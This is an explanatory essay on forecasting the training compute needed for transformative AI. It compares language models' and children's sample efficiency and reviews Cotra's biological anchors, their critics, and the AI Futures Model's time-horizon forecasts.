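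The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learns both to predict the next token from the ones before it, as GPT models do, and to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, as BERT models do. It scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. These were the best results in the review by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. They note that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

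Harder tests show a wider gap. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model on the Strict-Small leaderboard averaged 42.25 over nine tests as of 8 September 2026. An autonomous AI research system, Qiushi Engine, had produced that model. Its last round of training hid more of the nearby clues in each passage to make the model use information from further back. Among the ten models the paper compares, scores for everyday physical knowledge ranged from 36 to 41, where guessing gets 37.5. Scores for keeping track of objects ranged from 17 to 29, and guessing would get 20 on the 2025 version of that test, which has five possible answers. In the Strict track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a record of 59.54 on a test of basic world knowledge where guessing gets 50.

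The same ten models scored 67 to 73 on BLiMP, well below GPT-BERT's 81 from the same number of words. One likely reason is that the 2024 contest didn't limit how many times a model could train on the same text. Entries that year tended to score higher when they used more training compute. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports no strong relationship between compute and score in either text track after the organisers introduced a limit.

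More compute per word does not fully explain the winners' scores. When the organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the 2025 rules for Strict-Small, its best version averaged 57.3 on the language tests. GPT-2 Small, a plain next-token model at least three times the size, averaged 49.1 after the same number of passes over the same text. The 2025 winner, AMLM, reached 58.3 by hiding the tokens it predicted least well. In the Strict track, no new entry beat GPT-BERT on those tests.

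All of these models use very little compute compared with a brain. The organisers' Strict version of GPT-BERT has 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, repeats included, which comes to 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. At Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does that much in 20 minutes. A child who hears 100 million words in 13 years hears one every four seconds on average, so the brain performs 4 × 10^15 FLOP per word, over 300,000 times as much as GPT-BERT. Most of that work has nothing to do with language, but even if only a hundredth of it does, the ratio is still over 3,000. BabyLM's results therefore don't show how well a model would do with both as many words and as much compute as a child has.

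### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a similar comparison. In the Atari 100k test, a program learns each of 26 games from 100,000 decisions. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) equates these to 1.85 hours of play, about what a person needs to become reasonably good. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program practised each game 500 times as long.

Researchers score an agent on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional player is 100%. In the table, the results for *Alien* and *Amidar* come from *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), whose method averages several networks' estimates of how good each move is. The results for the other games come from *NASDAQ* (June 2026), and the professional's scores for those games come from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

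| Game | Random play | Agent after two hours | Professional | Agent on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 185 | 1,205 | 7,128 | 15% |
| *Amidar* | 12 | 292 | 1,720 | 16% |
| *Bank Heist* | 14 | 35 | 753 | 3% |
| *Breakout* | 1.7 | 17 | 30.5 | 53% |
| *Boxing* | 0.1 | 75 | 12.1 | 620% |

The mean of the five is 142%, although the agents beat the professional in only one game. An agent can therefore be "above human level" on average and still have learned very little in some games. *Boxing* requires only quick reactions against a single opponent. In *Alien* and *Amidar*, the player has to avoid pursuers in a maze.

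These agents also use compute to make up for scarce experience. Some learn a model of the game and practise inside it, turning two hours of real play into many more hours of simulated play. EfficientZero V2, which held the record in mid-2025, searches through possible futures before every move. This search reduces the experience it needs but increases the compute required for both learning and playing.

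The scale doesn't account for the professional's advantage. A person playing an unfamiliar maze game can already see separate objects, expects walls to be solid, and has probably played other games. The agent starts with random connections and has to learn from the screen and the score that a moving patch of pixels is an enemy.

### What a child starts with

Evolution may have given people part of what a model has to learn. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to work out grammar by statistics alone, so they must be born with limits on the kinds of grammar they consider.

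English questions are the standard example. To turn "the dog is hungry" into a question, a child moves "is" to the front. For "the dog that is barking is hungry", a child who moved the first "is" would say "is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule is to move the "is" of the main clause, which depends on the sentence's structure and not only on its word order. Sentences that distinguish the two rules are rare in speech to children. Models trained on 9.6 million words of speech to children failed to follow the structural rule, and Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 scores barely above chance on forming questions, whether it is trained on 10 million words or 50 million.

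Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted Chomsky, because they need inhuman amounts of text to do consistently well. They add that the models' failures with less text don't prove that inborn grammar is necessary. The models in these experiments were small and used little compute, so they may have lacked capacity or training rather than an inborn rule.

The genome limits how much evolution could have built into the brain. It has about three billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it can store at most six billion bits, or 750 MB. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, so even if the whole genome were devoted to building it, there would be only one bit for every 17,000 synapses. That is too little to store a lifetime's worth of learned connections. But 750 MB is plenty for a learning method, a rough wiring plan and a set of drives, and a few well-chosen bits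 can greatly reduce the experience needed to learn. A single bit would be enough to choose between the two rules for questions once the brain could represent both.

Children also see, hear and touch what people talk about, which may explain why models learn so slowly from text alone, but the evidence is mixed. Blind children learn to speak, so sight can't be essential, though *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* notes that it may make learning faster. BabyLM entrants could train models on captioned pictures, but none of those models beat the organisers' baselines. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the image data they supplied held the entrants back. Training on text that resembles a child's experience hasn't consistently helped either. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same score on BLiMP as those trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia.

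Senses may matter more for meaning than for grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trains models on the speech that individual children heard, finds that grammar keeps improving with more words at this scale, while meaning and world knowledge improve much less. A child can learn that unsupported things drop by watching a cup fall, but people seldom say so. The weak scores on everyday physical knowledge fit this explanation, but confirming it would take a much better experiment with video and touch.

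A child can also choose what to attend to, and ask questions. Researchers have tried to copy this by presenting easy sentences before hard ones, with no consistent benefit. Methods in which the model's own errors determine what it practises have worked better, but one of them, AMLM, beat the best GPT-BERT baseline by only one point. Models in a separate track could get feedback from a larger teacher model, but none outperformed the models in the Strict track, which only read text.

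The brain's learning rule may be better than those used to train language models. GPT-BERT beat GPT-2 by eight points with the same training text and a smaller model, which is direct evidence that the rule matters. But nobody has shown that changing the rule can close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Byrnes argues in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that a program with the brain's learning algorithm would have about the brain's sample efficiency. That follows if the program gets similar data and the algorithm includes whatever evolution built in. He assumes for the sake of argument that the algorithm exists, differs fundamentally from today's neural networks, and is simple enough for people to understand. Under those assumptions, we couldn't use the poor sample efficiency of language models to estimate what such a program would need.

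### Buying data with compute

Another explanation is that the brain is an enormous network that gets very little data. It has about a million synapses for every word a child hears by 13, while a language model that follows the usual advice has one parameter for every 20 tokens of training text. Until recently, large networks did badly with little data because they overfitted, memorising their training text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text.

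Kim and colleagues tested how far compute can replace text. They point out that text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the compute companies use for pre-training grows fourfold. They fixed the data at 200 million tokens and increased the compute. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value. With this change, larger models did better every time, up to seven parameters per token.

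Training several models and averaging their predictions helped more than enlarging one. Each model starts from different random numbers and learns somewhat different patterns. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimate that their best method needs 5.17 times less text than the standard one, based on extrapolating to unlimited model size and an unlimited number of models.

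The simplest way to use more compute on a fixed amount of text is to train on it repeatedly. Up to four passes are almost as good as new text, but after that the gains for a single model shrink quickly. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) found a way to keep improving over many more passes. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, slightly less than a child hears. Every two passes, they saved a copy of the model, then pushed the model away from that copy so that it would find a different solution. Each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before. After 960 passes in total, the combined copies predicted new text as well as a standard model trained on 12.9 times as much data.

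Using the formula, 960 passes take about 10^21 FLOP. The formula ignores that the model runs ten of its thirty layers five times for each token, so the true figure is nearer 2.4 × 10^21. Training an ordinary model of the same size on one pass through 1.29 billion different tokens would take 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. By this rough comparison, the 13-fold saving in data took about 170 times as much compute. Returns also diminished, as going from 256 passes to 960 raised the saving only from 12-fold to 12.9-fold.

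Even this is less than a hundredth of the compute per word that a child's brain uses, if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the two are about equal. The combined model correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions, most of which offer four choices. If the low brain estimate is right, a shortage of compute can't explain why a child learns so much more from the same number of words.

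Using more compute per token can reduce the total compute needed for training. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) tests models that run their layers several times on each token before predicting the next one. For small models trained on a lot of text, this reduced the data needed by a larger factor than it increased the compute per token, so total training compute fell.

Current methods that use extra compute to learn from less data thus cut the data needed for general pre-training by a factor of about 5 to 13. In a narrower test, Kim and colleagues continued training a model on mathematics after it had learned from ordinary text. Their ensemble did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion. Savings of this size cover a little over one of the five orders of magnitude between the amount of language a child hears and the amount a current model is trained on.

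### Training once and running many copies

Poor sample efficiency raises training compute because the model has to process more tokens. Inference compute depends on the model's size, not on how much text it was trained on, so inference takes more compute only if learning from less data requires a larger model, several models at once, or repeated layers. Combining eight models takes eight times as much compute per answer. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this increase by distilling eight models into one with 300 million parameters, which kept 83% of the improvement.

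Developers also train a model only once. Training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token, and running the model afterwards takes two, so training uses as much compute as running the model on three times its training text. For the model with 100 billion parameters, that is 30 trillion tokens. A service with a billion users would reach this total after 30,000 tokens per user, or a few long conversations each. Every person has to learn to speak separately, whereas a company can copy a trained model for almost nothing. A model that needs 100,000 times as much text as a child may therefore still be the cheaper way to get a million workers.

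A trained model can learn from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. For example, a user can define an invented word, use it in two sentences and ask the model for a third. On tasks like this, a model may need no more examples than an adult does. But a model needs a lot of training text to acquire this ability. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models couldn't reliably learn from prompts. According to earlier work they cite, the circuits involved, which locate an earlier occurrence of a token and what followed it, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 20 to 40 times what a child hears by age 13.

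A model retains what it learns from a prompt only while the text stays in the prompt. Byrnes expects that a human-level system will have to learn things permanently while it runs, in which case poor sample efficiency would increase the compute needed to run it as well as to train it. Training on a document once takes three times as much compute as reading it, so a model that has to train on each new document 100 times uses 300 times as much compute on it as a model that reads it once.

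## Cotra's biological anchors: from running a brain to training a model

Carlsmith estimates that 10^15 operations per second are enough to run a system that already works. But the system has to be trained first, so a forecast of when it will arrive depends on how much compute training takes. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to derive that amount from the compute needed to run the system. TAI stands for transformative AI, which in her report means roughly a system that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, or about 30% a year instead of 3%. She estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using six biological comparisons that she calls anchors.

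### From a running cost to a training total

Cotra takes 10^15 FLOP/s as the brain's speed. She assumes a transformative model will be about ten times less efficient, so it will need 10^16, give or take about three orders of magnitude. She counts FLOP per "subjective second", the amount of work a person does in one second, so that speeding up the model doesn't change the figure.

Cotra also needs the model's size, because larger networks need more training data. Each parameter in a typical network is used in 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs. To keep up with a person's speech, reading and reactions, the network has to run 0.1 to 10 times a second, so each parameter accounts for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second. She settles on about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

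She uses the results of existing networks to estimate how much training data a model needs. The number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, P. In a worked example, she uses the formula 1,700 × P^0.8, which gives 6.5 × 10^14 examples for 3 × 10^14 parameters, or about two per parameter.

An example can be very short or very long. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once whether it was right, while a model that runs a company may have to wait years. Cotra calls this wait the horizon length: the subjective time a model has to run before its trainers can judge the result and adjust its parameters. The model uses compute for all of that time, so:

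training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The worked example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Cotra assumes that it is larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and that each example lasts an hour. The model then needs 6.5 × 10^10 examples:

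10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 = 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Cotra put the cost at about $200 million in 2020. If the trainers could judge the model after every second of play, the total would be 3,600 times lower.

### How long before anyone can judge the result

Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude, and total training compute is proportional to horizon length.

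Her argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly current methods learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft*, practised for 400,000 subjective years, while people become professionals in a few. Cotra doubted that researchers would soon design a learning method as efficient as a person's. She thought they would more likely use a slow method to produce a model that learns quickly, which is called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have produced fast learners in this way, and each test of whether one animal learned better than another took about a generation. If training a model works similarly, each example could last months or years.

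She also gives several reasons why the horizon may be much shorter. People can often judge a step long before its final result, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. A long decision can be split into short pieces of reasoning that a model learns separately. Some long-term behaviour may be so simple that a model can learn it from a few examples. OpenAI's program for the game *DOTA* beat people after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game takes about 20 minutes. It was very strong in fast fights but only decent at planning the whole game.

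Most jobs mix skills with short and long horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the examples last one second, the same fraction of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 0.8, the average is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long.

Later work has tested parts of this scheme. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* discusses experiments with models that learned by trial and error. The compute they needed rose as a power of model size, with an exponent similar to that of other networks, but the multiplier varied a lot between tasks. These results support the form of Cotra's equation but don't give a value for the horizon. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests calculating the compute for each stage of training separately, since a language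 model's pre-training has a horizon of one token and later training on people's ratings arguably has a longer one.

### The six anchors

Cotra gives each anchor a probability of being the right guide to the compute needed:

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^27, later raised to 10^28 | 5% |
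| Short horizon | A network near the brain's scale, with 1 to 1,000 seconds per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | The same running cost, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A network near the brain's scale, with 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^38 | 15% |
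| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that training would take more compute than any anchor implies. Her medians for the three horizons are somewhat lower than the equation gives with single central values, presumably because she combined whole ranges of values. For the medium horizon, the equation gives 2 × 10^35.

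The evolution anchor is the product of two rough guesses. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumes that around 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP in total. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives the figure as 10^45, 10,000 times what Cotra calculated. Ahuja and Schmidt's draft *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* works from the energy available to animals instead and gets upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40. These limits are at most five times lower than Cotra's figure, a small difference in a table that spans fourteen orders of magnitude.

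The genome anchor reflects that evolution searched among genomes of 750 MB rather than among all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network in which so few parameters controlled so much computation. She also thought the anchor implied that training a model able to learn new video games would cost only about $2 million, so somebody should already have made one.

Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around a million dollars. If a transformative model had needed no more than that, some company would probably have trained one. For every anchor, Cotra therefore gave totals up to 10^23 FLOP a probability of zero and reduced the probability of totals between 10^23 and 10^27. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, far more than for any other anchor, and raised its median to 10^28.

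### One lifetime of computing

The lifetime anchor starts from the time an intelligent person takes to reach peak productivity, which Cotra puts at about a billion seconds, or 32 years:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a third of a lifetime, and GPT-4 took 20 lifetimes. A note written by a chatbot in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* quotes Epoch AI's estimates for two models released in 2025: about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 (50 lifetimes) and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5 (over 100). If the largest runs have kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the rate that Alexander's review gives for recent years, those of late 2026 will have taken about 10^27 FLOP, or 1,000 lifetimes. Even if the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime is 10^26 FLOP, which GPT-4.5 also exceeded.

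GPT-3 wrote fluent text, but Cotra considered it much less useful than a person for almost any job that uses language. Models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP can write working software and finish long video games, and by late 2026 AI had proved theorems, such as VP ≠ VNP, that specialists had failed to prove for decades. These models have not made the economy grow ten times as fast, and their training still uses over 100,000 times as many words as a child hears. A lifetime of computation was therefore not enough for a transformative system with the methods people had. It may still be enough with a better method, since a child becomes a capable adult with that much computation.

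Cotra multiplied the 10^24 figure by 1,000 because she did not expect it to be enough in 2020. Her adjusted figure of 10^28 assumes the methods of that year. If better methods have cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, GPT-4.5's training in early 2025 was equivalent to 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms, about 140 times its physical total. On the lifetime anchor, a run of that size had a roughly even chance of producing a transformative model. GPT-4.5 was not transformative, which is moderate evidence against an anchor that already had only 5% of the weight.

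### The cost of raising an engineer

Running a model at 10^16 FLOP/s for a year takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Training it takes 30 million times as much on Cotra's short-horizon anchor and 100 billion times as much on her medium-horizon anchor. Byrnes has pointed out that such ratios look strange beside a person's, since raising an engineer takes about 20 times the resources of a year of the engineer's work, whereas extrapolating from language models gave a ratio of several hundred million.

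The usual advice of 20 training tokens per parameter gives a similar number. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would train on 6 × 10^15 tokens. At three tokens a second, about a person's reading speed, processing them would take 63 million years. Training takes three times as much compute per token as running does, so training the model would take about 190 million times as much compute as running it for a year at that speed. For Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives a ratio of nearly 500,000.

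One possible explanation is that the engineer's 20 years leave out evolution, which gave the newborn brain things that a model has to acquire during training. Cotra's case for a long horizon relies on this idea. Byrnes objects that a training run should be compared to a person's learning after birth rather than to evolution. He compares the genome to a program's source code. If he is right, evolution's work corresponds to the research needed to invent a learning method, which is part of (f). Researchers don't have to repeat that work by trial and error over generations, and they can reuse the code they write for every later training run.

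The learning rule may also be part of why models learn less efficiently than people. As Cotra describes it, a person can reason about what a single new fact implies and change only the relevant beliefs, while standard training applies the same kind of small correction after every example. Researchers had used that method for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so she did not expect it to match the efficiency of human learning soon.

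The extrapolation may also assume too large a model. Adding parameters raises both the compute per example and the number of examples needed, so a tenfold error in the model's size produces a 60-fold error in total training compute. A frontier model now uses about 200 billion parameters for each token, 1,500 times fewer than the 3 × 10^14 in Cotra's 2020 calculation. If models not much larger than this turn out to be transformative, the ratio will never reach hundreds of millions.

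If a computer takes a year to train a model and has enough memory, the number of copies it can then run at human speed equals the ratio of training to running. With a ratio of 20, a company could run 20 artificial engineers on the machines it had used for training. With Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, it could run 100 billion, more than ten for every person alive.

### Whether 10^24 could be enough after all

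In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes answers Cotra's reasons for giving this anchor little weight. His replies rest on the assumption that people will eventually find a learning algorithm unlike today's networks.

Cotra thought the anchor could be right only if a much smaller model than she expected were enough, or if researchers greatly reduced the data a large model needs. Neither possibility fitted the behaviour of existing networks. Byrnes replies that a different algorithm need not follow the same trends. Cotra also argued that companies could already have afforded such a training run, and Byrnes answers that they couldn't run an algorithm nobody knew.

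They also disagree about the factor of 1,000. Cotra based it partly on Christiano's comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which the human versions typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times more energy to make and 10 to 1,000 times more to run. Byrnes considers this double counting, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into operations on a chip. Byrnes calculates that a chip performing five billion FLOP per joule would need 200 kilowatts to simulate a brain that uses 20 watts, which already makes the machine 10,000 times less efficient. Multiplying by another 1,000 would raise its power use to 200 megawatts for no clear reason.

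Byrnes expects the true factor to be well below one after a few years of improvement, because engineers would write the algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. For example, 30 neurons can form a circuit that sends a wave of activity around a loop. A program can produce the same signal with a single sine function.

Byrnes's objection to double counting is sound if somebody has the brain's algorithm. But Cotra also based the factor on evidence from existing models. GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. That evidence was relevant because she was estimating what researchers could do with 2020 methods and two to five years of work. Byrnes is asking what training would take once somebody discovers the brain's algorithm, which may not happen for decades. Given that discovery, he thinks there is more than a 25%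 chance that training would cost less than $10 million, and that companies would be using the method on an industrial scale within ten years.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the method

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, calling it "The Trick That Never Works" in the title of an essay. Alexander (2022) reviews both sides in *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky's central objection is that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. For instance, a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes from this that an AI will too.

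Yudkowsky did offer one comparison, with some embarrassment. According to Alexander's 2022 review, he thought Moravec had gone wrong by ignoring training, and that the compute needed for training lay somewhere between the figures for evolution and a human childhood. He expected new methods to make AI less like evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and more like a child, who learns as much as possible from each experience. Cotra's anchors cover the same range, from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, but Yudkowsky thought nobody understood enough to say where in it the answer lay.

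Cotra's best defence is that her main anchors take only the compute needed to run the model from biology. She bases the amount of training data on experiments with artificial networks, and lowers the total compute over time to allow for algorithmic progress. The figure taken from the brain is still a weak point, because a brain's FLOP/s do not determine how large an artificial network has to be, and the frontier models of 2026 have far fewer parameters than she assumed.

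The evolution anchor is easier to criticize. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the computation in nematodes has no bearing on how people evolved, and that including it should have made readers suspicious of the rest. Cotra gives a reason to think that evolution was wasteful. By her figures, AlphaStar's training took less computation than all animals' brains perform in one second, yet it produced an expert *StarCraft* player. She used the evolution anchor mainly as an upper limit, an amount of computation that would very probably be enough. But it counts only the computation in animals' brains, and simulating their environment in enough detail for intelligence to evolve might take more computation than the brains did.

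Averaging over very different anchors may also make the forecast seem more reliable than it is. Alexander points out that using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that errors cancel only when each guess is reasonable. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five, but this doesn't hold if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the true answer.

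### Forecast growth and actual growth

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, summarises the 2020 result as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. To turn estimates of training compute into dates, she had to forecast how fast effective compute would grow. That depends on how much companies spend, how much computation a dollar buys and how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed.

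Alexander's February 2026 review compares these forecasts with what happened, using a report card that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data. Crox was grading Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's work by letting AI speed up AI research, but most of Crox's criticisms apply to both forecasts.

According to Epoch AI's figures, physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and better methods contributed a further factor of 3.0, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year (the two factors are rounded). Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Their forecast happens to equal the actual growth in physical compute, but the figure to compare it with is the 10.7-fold growth in effective compute.

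Both forecasters were close on spending and hardware prices, though they ignored that companies would run each training job for longer. They were furthest off on algorithmic progress, which they expected to be about 30% a year when it was 200%. If they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic progress to contribute 1.3-fold, they must have expected physical compute to grow about 2.8-fold. Algorithmic progress then accounts for about three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. With the original settings of Davidson's interactive model, effective compute grew only about 2.5-fold a year, which would lower that share to a little over half.

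Cotra had warned that this was the weakest part of her work: "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's trend for image classifiers, in which the compute needed fell 1.7-fold each year. She then assumed a slower rate, partly because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but can't yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Even the unadjusted rate is well below the three- to fourfold annual gains for language models that Byrnes lists in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

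For the medium-horizon anchor, she also capped the total gain from better methods at about a thousandfold by 2100. At threefold a year, the gain would reach that cap in a little over six years, by late 2026.

A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. It starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in mid-2020 and keeps each rate constant:

| Anchor | Training FLOP | Year reached at 3.6-fold a year | Year reached at 10.7-fold a year |
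|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Even the evolution anchor becomes feasible sooner at the faster rate than the medium-horizon anchor does at the slower rate. This supports a criticism by the blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that Cotra's conclusion depended mainly on assuming that Moore's law would continue. Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong to single out Moore's law but right that one or two roughly guessed growth rates could determine the result.

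Neither rate can stay constant for long, because spending can't keep multiplying every year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the gains from better methods grow with scale, algorithmic progress would also slow as spending growth slows.

Putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model moves its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that this agrees with current opinion, but agreement between forecasts doesn't show that they are right. We can check the growth rates directly against what has happened since 2020, but that record is much weaker evidence about the training requirement, because nobody has yet trained a transformative model. If the true requirement is 10^38 FLOP rather than 3 × 10^34, correcting the growth rates alone won't give the right date.

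Alexander tries to test the horizons using a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete, and by early 2026 its figure was approaching a day. Alexander concludes that this rules out the anchor based on seconds. But METR's figure measures something different from Cotra's horizon length, which is how long a model has to run in training before anyone can judge its performance. A model can learn from short examples and then complete a long task. Language models learn mostly by predicting one token at a time and now finish tasks that take people hours, which is some evidence for a short training horizon. Their training also used far less than 10^31 FLOP, so their failure to be transformative yet is only weak evidence against the anchor based on seconds.

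Since 2024, progress has also come from letting models reason at length before answering, which uses inference compute that a training total leaves out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* considers this the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. It notes that GPT-5 probably took less than ten times as much compute to train as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each taken about 100 times as much as the one before. A reader replied that the gain is limited, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Alexander doubts that longer reasoning explains much of the error in Cotra's dates. Still, the same training total can produce different abilities depending on how much compute the finished model may use, and Cotra's equation fixes that amount at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

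## The AI Futures Model: a forecast anchored on observed performance

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, starts from what AI systems have already done, whereas Cotra started from the brain's speed. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that the trend in AI systems' test results has become better evidence about the compute needed than any comparison with the brain.

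The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI system that could replace an AI company's whole programming staff. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the company's best researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments. A later milestone is an AI that equals or beats top human experts at virtually all mental work.

To predict when the automated coder will arrive, the forecasters need to know how much effective compute it takes to create one. This falls under quantity (f), the resources needed to create a system.

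### From task length to a date

METR's time horizon for an AI system is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

The forecasters first estimate the effective compute of the leading models at each point on this trend, which gives them task length as a function of effective compute. They extend the curve to the task length they think an automated coder must manage, and read off the effective compute at that point. They then project growth in chips, staff and better methods to forecast when a company will have that much. The date is earlier if AI speeds up research before then.

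This calculation doesn't use an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, and the December 2025 description mentions none in the later stages, which compare AI with people by the quality of their research. The closest thing to a brain figure is a footnote in which Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wants to reconcile the model with "soft upper bounds such as 'just do human uploads.'" An upload is a simulation of a person's brain, so the compute needed to run one would be quantity (b). However, the compute requirement for the automated coder is a single number, so anyone who preferred Cotra's anchors could use them to set it without changing the rest of the model.

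The forecast's weak point is the time horizon, or task length, that an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo asked in December 2025 whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether 100 years would be needed. Suppose the time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every four months, roughly the pace he cites for recent models. It then reaches a working month (167 hours) in spring 2027, a working year (2,000 hours) in mid-2028 and 100 working years in late 2030.

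The doublings may also speed up. If AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, the time horizon must become infinite at some point, which cannot happen if it doubles at a steady rate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing the parameter for this speed-up could by itself move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33.

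Slower growth in compute would have the opposite effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) proposes a theory in which the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if companies run short of chips or money, the time horizon would grow more slowly.

Measurements of time horizons are getting less precise. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR's test has few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The result also depends on the kind of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A system with a 12-hour horizon on METR's test might therefore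 have a horizon of about 240 hours on the easily checked software tasks and one as short as four hours on the company tasks.

### From uplift to a date

These problems led the group to look for other anchors. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster a company's software engineers work because of AI. The group gives uplift the most weight. Uplift is harder to measure than task length, but they have a better idea of how much uplift an automated coder corresponds to.

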